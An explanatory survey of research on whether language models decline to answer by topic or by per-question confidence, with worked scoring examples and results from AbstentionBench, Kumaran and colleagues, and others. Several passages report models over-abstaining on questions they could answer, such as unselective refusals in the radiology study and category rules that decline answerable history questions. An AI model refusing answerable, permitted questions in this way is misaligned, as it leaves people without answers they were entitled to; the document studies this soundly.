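# Whether language models decide to guess or abstain by category or by question

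## What it means to abstain by category or by question

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. When asked a factual question, it usually gives a fluent answer, whether right or wrong. It can also decline to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. They study it because a confident false answer often does more harm than no answer, and because ordinary benchmarks reward guessing by scoring an error and an "I don't know" the same.

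Suppose two models are asked who commanded a small Baltic fortress in 1573, and both reply that they don't know. The first model gets most history questions wrong and learned in training to decline them. It would have declined this one even if the commander's name had appeared in its training data a thousand times. The second model declined because its probability was spread thinly over a dozen names. It will answer the next question if that question is about a fortress whose commander it can name. The two replies are identical, so this exchange alone isn't enough to tell the models apart.

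The first model follows a category rule, meaning it answers or abstains according to the topic or type of question, regardless of how likely it is to answer the particular question correctly. The second responds to item-level uncertainty, meaning a low probability that its answer to the particular question is right. A category can be a subject, such as history, or a format. For example, a model follows a category rule if it answers yes-or-no questions, where even a random guess has a fair chance of being right, and declines open-ended ones.

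Some authors use the word abstention more widely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as refusal to answer a query and considers three grounds for it: the question has no good answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or a reply would conflict with human values, as when someone wants help causing harm. The dispute about categories concerns the second ground, where the question has an answer but the model doesn't know it. Questions without an answer can mislead in this dispute, because a model can learn to decline some of them by reading comprehension alone. For example, "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has no factual answer for any model, large or small.

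That last example comes from *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025), which distinguishes question-side from model-side information. Question-side information is what any reader could learn from the wording, such as the subject and the format. Model-side information is specific to one model, such as whether it holds the fact. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a program can predict its errors well just by spotting the history questions.

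To find out how far such shortcuts go, Seo and colleagues use a question-only predictor, which uses the question text, and nothing from inside the model, to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They build it on a sentence encoder, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers summarising its meaning. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, too few to store much knowledge of the world. They train the predictor on the record of which questions a much larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, got right. Any success the predictor has does not come from the larger model's knowledge of the item.

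The distinction between abstaining by category and abstaining by question becomes less sharp as the categories get narrower. History can be divided into periods and periods into places, and a rule that treats commanders of minor Baltic fortresses as their own category comes close to judging each question individually. But even a very narrow category rule cannot separate two questions that look alike to an outside reader and differ only in whether the model knows the answer.

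### When an answer is worth giving

Whether a model ought to decline depends on what an error costs. Take a score of +1 for a correct answer, −L for an error and 0 for an abstention, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. The expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering therefore pays when p(1 + L) exceeds L, that is, when

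p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which give thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With a penalty of 1, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. With a penalty of 3, its expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so abstaining scores better.

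The thresholds are the same if the examiner gives partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for an abstention, where t = L/(1 + L). Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t recovers the values +1, −L and 0. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) prefer a scale of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention, because the expected gain from answering is then p − t. The best decision is the same on all these scales. A developer who trains a model on such a scheme is using a ternary reward, which has separate values for a correct answer, an abstention and an error.

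The formula takes p as given, and the two policies differ in how they estimate it. A model that abstains by category uses the success rate for the whole category, while one that abstains by question uses an estimate for the single question.

### Two domains of a hundred questions

Suppose there are two domains, A and B, with 100 questions each. If the model answered every question, it would get 80 right in A and 20 in B. An error loses 1 point, so the threshold for answering is a 0.5 probability of being right.

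| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Answer all of A, none of B | 80 | 20 | 100 | 50% | 20% | 60 |
| Answer only what it would get right | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0% | 100 |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. The category rule, in the middle row, does far better than answering everything, so a model might well settle on it during training. It still misses 40 available points, half in each domain, because the model gives 20 wrong answers in A and declines 20 questions in B that it would have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention.

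The category rule and perfect item-level knowledge have the same coverage, so counting how often a model says "I don't know" cannot distinguish them, but their selective risks differ. Terven and colleagues relate coverage and selective risk to the score on the +1/−L scale: score per question = (1 + L) × coverage × (1 − selective risk − threshold). A policy therefore scores higher than always abstaining only if the fraction of its answers that are correct exceeds the threshold. The category rule scores 2 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.3 per question, or 60 points over 200 questions.

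If the model states 80% confidence in every answer in A and 20% in every answer in B, it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Exactly 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, as are exactly 20% of those it gives at 20%.

A calibrated score may not separate right answers from wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination, and researchers usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

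With 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, there are 10,000 pairs to compare. In 6,400 of them (80 × 80), the right answer comes from A, the wrong one comes from B, and the right answer has the higher confidence. In 400 (20 × 20), the right answer comes from B, the wrong one comes from A, and the right answer has the lower confidence. The remaining 3,200 pairs lie within a single domain, where every answer has the same confidence, so each counts as a half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80.

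Within both A and B, every pair of items is tied in confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated and show good pooled discrimination while having no information about individual items.

Calibration is even easier to achieve than this. A model that answered half of the 200 questions correctly and stated 50% confidence for every one would also be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.5. Ghinassi, Nguyen Gia La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, warn of this case, in which a confidence score does little more than repeat the average success rate.

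Ghinassi and colleagues also show that pooled AUROC can mislead on real data. Their benchmark has four parts, covering audio, visual and mixed questions, with accuracy ranging from roughly 40% on the hardest part to over 80% on the easiest. One method asks the model under test how likely its answer is to be right. With the open model MiniCPM-o, it reached an AUROC of 0.698 on the pooled questions, but only 0.656 when the researchers computed AUROC within each part and averaged the results. A competing method, based on the geometry of the model's written reasoning, scored lower on the pooled questions (0.650) but slightly higher on the average (0.660). Much of the first method's pooled lead came from higher confidence on the easier parts. The researchers' explanation is close to the A-and-B arithmetic, since most pairs of right and wrong answers come from two different parts. The study used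 confidence scores that researchers computed or asked for, and the models were not declining to answer.

The obvious remedy is to measure within each domain, as *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) does for 33 models on six domains of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Within models, a domain's accuracy was almost unrelated to its AUROC, which measures how well a model tells its right answers from its wrong ones (the correlation was 0.01). The AUROC for each model and domain is rough, because it typically rests on only 20 errors. The domains may also be the wrong units, because across models, subjects in the same domain were no more alike in AUROC than subjects in different domains.

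An AUROC of 0.5 within a domain shows that the confidence carries no item-level information there. A higher AUROC is weaker evidence of such information than it seems, because the domain may contain easy and hard sub-topics that a finer category rule could tell apart. Seo and colleagues found some of this. Their question-only predictor kept part of its predictive power even after they removed yes-or-no questions from some datasets and used different subjects for training and testing.

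They correct for this by taking the AUROC of a predictor that reads the model's internal state, subtracting that of the question-only predictor, and counting the remainder as the model-side contribution. On a pooled dataset, however, the remainder can be small even when the signal is strong. In the two-domain example, a question-only predictor would reach 0.80 by recognising the domain, so even a perfect item-level signal, with an AUROC of 1, would leave a remainder of only 0.20. It therefore makes sense to compute both AUROCs within each domain where the data allow it.

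### What happens as errors cost more

Raising the penalty shows the difference between the policies more clearly than any single score does. The category rule uses 80% for A and 20% for B, so its behaviour can change at only two thresholds. It abstains on every question in B once the threshold passes 0.2, and on every question in A once it passes 0.8.

For comparison, the model could instead have a graded confidence in each item, again perfectly calibrated. In A it is certain of 40 answers, 80% confident of another 40, 60% confident of 10 and 20% confident of the last 10. In B it is certain of 5, 80% confident of 10, 60% confident of 5 and 5% confident of the other 80. It would still get 80 right in A and 20 in B.

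| Penalty L | Answer threshold | Category rule: answers in A / B | Score | Item-level policy: answers in A / B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 / 0 | 60 | 90 / 20 | 78 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 100 / 0 | 20 | 80 / 15 | 55 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 40 / 5 | 45 |

As the penalty rises, the item-level policy gradually answers fewer questions in both domains, but it still answers a few in B at the highest penalty. At that penalty, no answers are worth giving under the category rule, while 45 still are under the graded confidence. Pooled AUROC rises fairly modestly, from 0.80 under the category rule to 0.94 under the graded confidence. Within the domains, it rises from 0.5 to 0.86 in A and 0.88 in B.

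To show that a model abstains by question, the answers it still gives must become more accurate as it declines more. Answering only some of the questions in a category is not enough, because a model that declined history questions at random, seven times in ten, would do the same. In the example, the accuracy of the answers given in A rises from 80% to 87%, then 90%, then 100% as the threshold rises. Random declining would leave it at 80%.

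Researchers can run a version of this test on real refusals by stating the threshold in the prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) explains that if a model follows this instruction and its beliefs about each question stay the same, its coverage cannot rise as the threshold rises, and it never answers a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from four families of small open models.

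At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, for up to 40% of the questions given to a single checkpoint, the model's decisions formed a pattern that no model following the threshold could have produced. A model that abstains on nine questions in ten may therefore be reacting to how the prompt words the option to abstain.

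Moon treats the two conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The category rule in the table shows why they are not sufficient, because it meets both. Its coverage never rises, and it never returns to a question it has dropped.

### Existence, use and training

Debates about whether models "know what they don't know" often conflate three questions: whether a model has an internal signal that tracks whether it knows a particular answer, whether its refusals depend on that signal, and whether training strengthens the signal. Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the other two.

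Evidence that a signal exists usually comes from measures that researchers extract from the model. A common one is the output of a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. Others are the probability the model assigns to its answer and the confidence it states when asked. A high AUROC for any of these within a single domain suggests that information about the individual question is available, though it may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

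A signal can vary from question to question and still have little to do with whether the answers are correct. Output consistency is how concentrated a model's probability is on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. A model that gives the same wrong date in nine tries out of ten is highly consistent but mostly wrong. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), which studies models trained to predict their own accuracy, found that the trained confidence followed output consistency more closely than true accuracy on multiple-choice sets of general and medical questions, while the reverse held on mathematics. Consistency and accuracy are both item-level signals because they differ between questions on the same topic, but the answer threshold applies only to accuracy.

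*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision to answer or abstain into two stages, an approach borrowed from research on people and animals. In the first stage, the model forms an answer and a level of confidence in it. In the second, a policy compares that confidence with a threshold and either gives the answer or abstains. A category rule could replace the second stage entirely, in which case the model might still form accurate confidence in the first stage, but that confidence would not affect whether it answered.

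Kumaran and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish abstaining by category from abstaining by question. They first measure the language model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, so that the option cannot affect the measurement. They then ask the same questions with the option added and test whether the earlier confidence predicts which ones the model declines. Their statistical analysis also includes a numerical summary of each question's meaning, which stands in for topic and type. If the refusals followed a category rule, this summary, rather than confidence, should predict them. Because a third factor could explain both confidence and refusal, they also alter the model's internal activations directly and check whether its refusals change.

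A model may have a usable probability and still not act on it. Moon tested this with prompts that stated the probability that a candidate answer was correct and the rule for deciding whether to answer or abstain, so the model did not have to estimate the probability itself. On a scale where 1 means a sharp switch at the threshold and 0 means that the threshold has no effect, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responded smoothly would also score well below 1, but Moon's worked example of such a model still scores 0.22. These checkpoints therefore had trouble acting on a probability even when they were given it, though they were small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

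When a model says "I don't know" more often and makes fewer errors after training, several different changes could have produced that behavior. The model may have become more cautious on all questions, or learned a rule for abstaining on certain categories. It may have begun to base its refusals on an existing internal signal of whether it knows the answer, or that signal may itself have improved.

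Better calibration also does not settle whether a model abstains by category or by question. Kumaran and colleagues calibrate their confidence scores by temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's scores by a common factor. This can bring stated confidence into line with accuracy, but it leaves the ranking of answers, and so the AUROC, unchanged. For the same reason, Terven and colleagues treat learning a more informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold to it as separate steps.

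Changing only a model's caution normally moves coverage and risk in the same direction, so a model that answers more questions also gets a larger share of its answers wrong. Improving both at once suggests better ranking. Terven and colleagues did this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by training a separate component to judge the answers of the model Qwen3-14B. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own calibrated confidence, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The component sees the question as well as the proposed answer, so the pooled figures cannot show how much of the gain came from recognising types of question. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the component again scored better than the filter, but worse than a system that declined every question.

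## The case that models go by the kind of question

Much of what looks like self-knowledge in a language model may be recognition of the type of question. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that knows little history but does know about Abraham Lincoln. A person with the same knowledge would notice that they knew the answer to a question about Lincoln. A predictor that has learned only which subjects the model is bad at will forecast an error, because the question is about history. It will still score well overall, since most of its forecasts about history are right. A model that chose when to say "I don't know" on the same basis would decline the Lincoln question even though it could have answered it.

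Features of a question other than its subject can also help predict errors. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with a numerical answer. Questions whose answers change over time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?", also tend to produce errors. Some patterns come from faulty answer keys. ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and its key lists only physics, though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that answers to "field of work" questions are often marked wrong, which reflects the answer key rather than the model's knowledge.

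Seo and colleagues have a related objection to SelfAware, a dataset that Yin and colleagues published in 2023 to measure whether models know what they don't know. It mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, such as "What is a happy life?", and scores models on telling the two apart. The "unanswerable" label is the same for every model, regardless of what each model knows. A model could therefore get a perfect score by declining philosophical and subjective questions as a category, and still make up an answer to a factual question it can't answer, such as who commanded the Baltic fortress.

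Declining such questions is useful, but a high score on SelfAware is indeed no evidence of item-level uncertainty. Researchers still use the dataset. For example, *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains models to abstain, reports refusal rates on it.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo and colleagues use their question-only predictor to measure how well the question text alone predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. They train it on the model's record of right and wrong answers, then test it on new questions. Its AUROC on those questions is the Approximate Question-side Effect. They then train a similar predictor on LLaMA-3-8B's hidden states, the numbers inside the model just before it answers, and subtract the first AUROC from the second to estimate the model-side contribution.

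The effect was between 0.67 and 0.69 on Mintaka and three other datasets, and 0.83 on ParaRel. ParaRel has 31 domains, which are types of fact, such as a person's field of work. The researchers trained their predictors on 15 of these domains, then tested them separately on new questions from the same 15 and on questions from the other 16.

| AUROC on ParaRel | LLaMA-3-8B, same domains | LLaMA-3-8B, new domains | LLaMA-3-70B, same domains | LLaMA-3-70B, new domains |
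|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Confidence in an ordinary answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Confidence in a one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Researchers cite results such as a probe's AUROC of 0.89 as evidence that models know what they know. In new domains, the probe lost nearly half of its lead over chance, and the question-only predictor lost most of its lead. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports a worse failure, with both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performing close to chance outside their training data.

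The last two rows of the table use the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely first words of its answer. An ordinary answer often begins by repeating a name from the question, which the model can do with high confidence even when it knows nothing about the name. Telling the model to answer in one word prevents this. One-word confidence did not fall in the new domains, so it does not seem to depend on having learned which domains are easy.

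This still does not show that one-word confidence is an item-level signal. The 16 new domains differ in difficulty, so a model that was simply more confident in its stronger domains would also get a good pooled AUROC, as in the example with domains A and B.

The size of the drop in the probe's AUROC is also hard to interpret, because changing the domains meant changing the test questions. The AUROC of ordinary confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.60, even though that measure depends very little on the training domains, so the new questions may be harder to rank. ParaRel is also an extreme case. On Mintaka, the researchers removed the yes-or-no and numerical questions and used different domains for training and testing. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, and the question-only predictor's fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

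### Difficulty is finer than category

The text of a question shows not only its category but also how obscure the subject is and how many facts the answer has to combine. Every prompt in Seo and colleagues' Explain dataset asks, in the same words, for an explanation of a named person, book, place or event. The question-only predictor reached 0.69 on this dataset, and 0.62 in new domains. The format never varies, so it cannot explain these scores. The encoder may have learned which names are famous, and a model whose refusals tracked fame would be making a rough judgment about each item.

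The case for shared, outwardly visible clues looks stronger with larger predictors. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two big models to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama3-70B would answer questions from the MMLU exam correctly. Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another company, predicted them with 78.2% accuracy. If Llama3-70B had private information about its own knowledge, its predictions should have been more accurate than Qwen2.5-72B's.

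However, Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either predictor. The tie is therefore weak evidence that private information doesn't exist. They also found that a question-only predictor trained on the records of eight models was about 2 percentage points more accurate than one trained on a single model's record. Different models tend to fail on the same questions, and a predictor can learn this without access to the model it is judging.

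Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that shared difficulty of this kind can hide private knowledge. Using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict whether a model answers correctly, either from its own hidden states or from those of another model reading the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's states usually worked about as well. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

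The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own states outperformed probes on the other model's states by about 5%, but in mathematics they had no advantage. Choosing such questions puts the other model's probes at a disadvantage, because signs that the other model knows the answer now predict that the model under test got it wrong. The same disadvantage applied in mathematics, where no gap appeared, so it probably does not explain the whole factual result.

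A more direct way to rule out both category and difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that pass their input through the same layers several times. Across different questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did. When the comparison was between two answers to the same question, the hidden states still carried a signal about correctness. The researchers read these states after the model had begun writing, so the signal may reflect how that attempt was going more than whether the model knew the answer beforehand.

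Seo and colleagues' subtraction assumes that the contributions of question and model add up, but AUROC is not additive. A useless predictor scores 0.5, so two useless predictors would add up to a perfect score. The two contributions also overlap, because an obscure question contains a rare name and also tends to leave the model unsure. The subtraction counts all of this overlap as part of the question's contribution.

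This affects one of their conclusions. On ParaRel, the remainder for the LLaMA-3-8B probe rose from 0.06 to 0.13 in new domains, and they take this as a sign that the probe was making more use of model-side information. But the room for improvement over the question-only predictor also grew, from 0.17 to 0.42. As a share of that room, the remainder fell from 35% to 30%. For LLaMA-3-70B, the remainder rose both in absolute terms and as a share of the room for improvement.

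### AbstentionBench

The studies discussed so far concern predictors that researchers trained, and a model's own refusals may depend on something else. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on refusals, with tests of 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions. The datasets mix questions that call for abstention with questions that have an answer. The researchers made three of the datasets from maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

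They sort the cases that call for abstention into six scenarios. The answer may be unknown to anyone, as with unsolved problems and future events. The question may rest on a false premise ("Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?"), depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training data ends. The context may lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much of a drug to give, or the user's intention may be unclear. Abstention here includes asking for clarification and correcting the premise, as well as saying "I don't know".

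Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each response as an abstention or not, and it matched human judgments 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstained on questions that called for abstention. On most datasets the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

Recall was nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, a set that includes questions about the future and unsolved problems. It was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical exam questions, after the researchers deleted all the information about the patient. The wording of a question about the future often shows that nobody can answer it, but a medical question without the patient's information still looks like an exam question, with a list of options to choose from. The models may have learned to decline questions like those in Known Unknowns and answer ones that look like exam questions.

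The effects of size and training also suggest that abstention is a policy that can change separately from knowledge. Average recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate but less willing to abstain:

| Model | Average accuracy | Average abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
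| DeepSeek R1 Distill, the same model after reasoning training | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, the same model after reasoning training | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway, so a complete absence of doubt does not explain why they answered.

But a model with no category rule could produce the same spread between datasets. Suppose it abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%. If its confidence falls below that on 95 of 100 questions about the future but only 5 of 100 medical questions, its recall will be 0.95 on the first set and 0.05 on the second. It might be overconfident about the medical questions because one option looks typical of the disease, even when the question describes no patient. A model that used a category rule to decline the first set and answer the second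 would have recall of 1 and 0, which is almost the same.

In most of AbstentionBench, the right response is also the same for every model, which is what Seo and colleagues criticise in SelfAware. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether models notice that a question has no answer, and it provides much less evidence about questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. Kirichenko and colleagues left SelfAware itself out because its questions aren't labelled by type, and they expected its results to resemble those of a similar dataset they did include.

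To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether, within one dataset, a model declines the questions it is less confident about. The public results don't allow this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page, which collects scores for 23 models, has only totals for each dataset, because the benchmark's creators did not release a label for each response. Kumaran and colleagues made this kind of comparison for GPT-4o by including its confidence and the features of the questions in a single regression.

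### Refusals in newer models

Papers such as *TIAR* (2026) and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which uses a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, still use AbstentionBench to test ways of training models to abstain. Other experiments show that newer commercial models still vary across kinds of question. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), researchers deleted the right answer from multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model chose a wrong one instead of declining. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong answer on 17% of questions in a reading comprehension set, 38% in a graduate-level science set and 54% in a set of medical questions with images.

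A rule of declining hard subjects would produce the opposite result. More likely, the model can rule out every option by checking it against a passage of text, whereas in medicine a wrong option may look plausible.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in one narrow field, giving eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, the abstention rate ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average. At first sight, each model seems to have a fixed level of caution for questions of this kind.

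The accuracy figures suggest that Astra was more selective. They imply that about 92% of the answers it gave were correct when the right answer was available. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which answered almost everything, was right about 58% of the time. Declining at random would not have raised Astra's accuracy, so it was declining the questions it was more likely to get wrong, unless it could have got about nine in ten of all the questions right. Yet it chose a wrong option 26% of the time when no right one was available, so its decision to answer may depend more on the question than on the options. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the marking may be wrong.

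Added caution can also be unselective. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), researchers added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, which led to 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across 13 models. Without the example, the models had averaged 0.70 on the questions they now declined and 0.745 on those they still answered, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. That difference could be due to chance, so the example seems to have made the models more cautious about the whole task rather than about their weak answers in particular.

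### Refusals about recent events

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives the clearest sign of a category rule in a model's own refusals. Kazei gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after its training data ends. The model got about two-thirds of the 153 obscure questions wrong but declined none of them. All 147 refusals were among the 488 questions about recent events. Nearly all of those questions mention a year, and the refusals almost always began with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff. If doubt alone had triggered refusals, the model should have declined some of the obscure questions too.

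Two other small models, from Google and Meta, had almost the same overall accuracy, between 30% and 32%, but different policies on when to decline. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent-event questions that it did not answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B declined 37%. The models were about equally good at the questions, so the difference seems to come from how their developers trained them to respond.

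The category does not explain every decision, because Qwen3-1.7B still answered 341 of the recent-event questions. Among the recent-event questions, a probe on the model's hidden states predicted which ones it would decline 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best predictor based on the question text. This alone does not show that doubt was responsible, because the probe reads the state just before the first word and may be detecting that the model is about to begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

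In another, more informative experiment, Kazei altered the model's internal activations to suppress refusals on 30 questions it had declined. The model then answered most of them but got at most two right, compared with 28% of the recent-event questions it had chosen to answer. The alteration itself did little damage, since 93% of a sample of previously correct answers stayed correct. Within the category, then, the model seems to have declined questions it was especially likely to get wrong. However, the sample is small, and most of the recent-event questions came from files written to provoke refusals, so a narrower category rule could also explain the difference.

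## The case that models consult their confidence in each answer

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) traces research on what models know about their own knowledge back to at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Such research measures how well calibrated a model's probabilities are on multiple-choice tests. Good calibration is not evidence about refusals, because a well-calibrated model may still answer every question.

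Kumaran and colleagues tested refusals directly in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Their study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is the main evidence that models decline a question because they have low confidence in their answer.

### The four phases

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult trivia questions. The researchers turned it into a multiple-choice test by having a language model write three wrong options for each question, of which one was close to the right answer and one was unrelated to it. For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and offers three people's names and "Golden Gate". The experiment had four phases:

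1. The model answered 1,000 questions with no option to decline. The researchers recorded its confidence, which is the probability it assigned to the option it chose. They calibrated this by temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions.
2. The model saw the same questions again with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence, and counted how often it abstained.
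4. The prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100%, and told the model to answer only if its confidence was higher.

In the first phase, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. In the second, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 56.6%.

### Confidence against its rivals

To test whether GPT-4o declined by category, the researchers compared confidence with three other measures as predictors of its refusals:

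- Difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options in varying positions, that got the question right.
- The retrieval score is how closely the question matches the text of Wikipedia articles that a search for it returns.
- Topic and type are represented by ten numbers for each question. A sentence encoder turns the question into 384 numbers, and a standard statistical method (principal component analysis) reduces these to the ten combinations that vary most between questions.

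They put all of these into a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of abstaining:

P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty + b₃ × retrieval + c₁E₁ + … + c₁₀E₁₀)

E₁ to E₁₀ are the ten components, and the function σ converts any number into a probability. Each coefficient measures how strongly one predictor affects abstention when the others are held fixed.

Confidence was by far the best single predictor of abstention. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming the same abstention rate for every question and 1 is perfect prediction. The figure was 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for the ten components together and 0.005 for the retrieval score. With all the predictors in one regression, the standardised effect of confidence (the effect of a typical-sized change in it) was 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor.

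A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, which they call its implicit threshold. Their published coefficients for confidence alone imply about 56%, so the threshold is uncertain. Either way, the change from abstaining to answering was gradual.

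The other three models gave similar results:

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when allowed | Right among the answers it then gave | Pseudo-R², rivals only | Pseudo-R², rivals plus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 0.044 | 0.153 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.034 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 0.055 | 0.121 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 0.084 | 0.143 |

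The fourth column follows from the shares of right and wrong answers. The paper also gives somewhat higher accuracies for Qwen and Gemma (73.1% and 60.5%), which don't match those shares.

Confidence improved the prediction for every model, but the other predictors (difficulty, the retrieval score, and the components that represent topic and type) also helped. In the main analysis, adding them to confidence raised GPT-4o's pseudo-R² from 0.106 to 0.139, far more than chance would produce. In Gemma, they reached 0.084 without confidence, and including confidence added 0.059. Difficulty alone reached only 0.026 in Gemma, so most of the 0.084 came from the retrieval score and the topic and type components.

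The ten components are also a crude stand-in for a category rule. They capture only 23% of the variation in the encoder's 384 numbers, so the rule a model follows might depend on features that the researchers discarded. The regression also assumes that abstention rises or falls steadily with each component. It would poorly capture a rule such as "decline questions about dates, but only in sport", which depends on a combination of features. If GPT-4o declined obscure sporting dates as a category and was also unsure of them, the regression could attribute those refusals to confidence when the category caused them.

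A further experiment on Gemma makes it less likely that the model's confidence merely reflects the topic. The researchers trained probes to predict Gemma's confidence from its activations in the first phase. A probe on activations from just before Gemma answered explained 58% of the variation in confidence. Probes on activations from the end of the question, before Gemma had read the options, explained none of it. If confidence reflected only the topic, it should have been predictable from the question alone, so it seems to depend on how Gemma processed the particular options.

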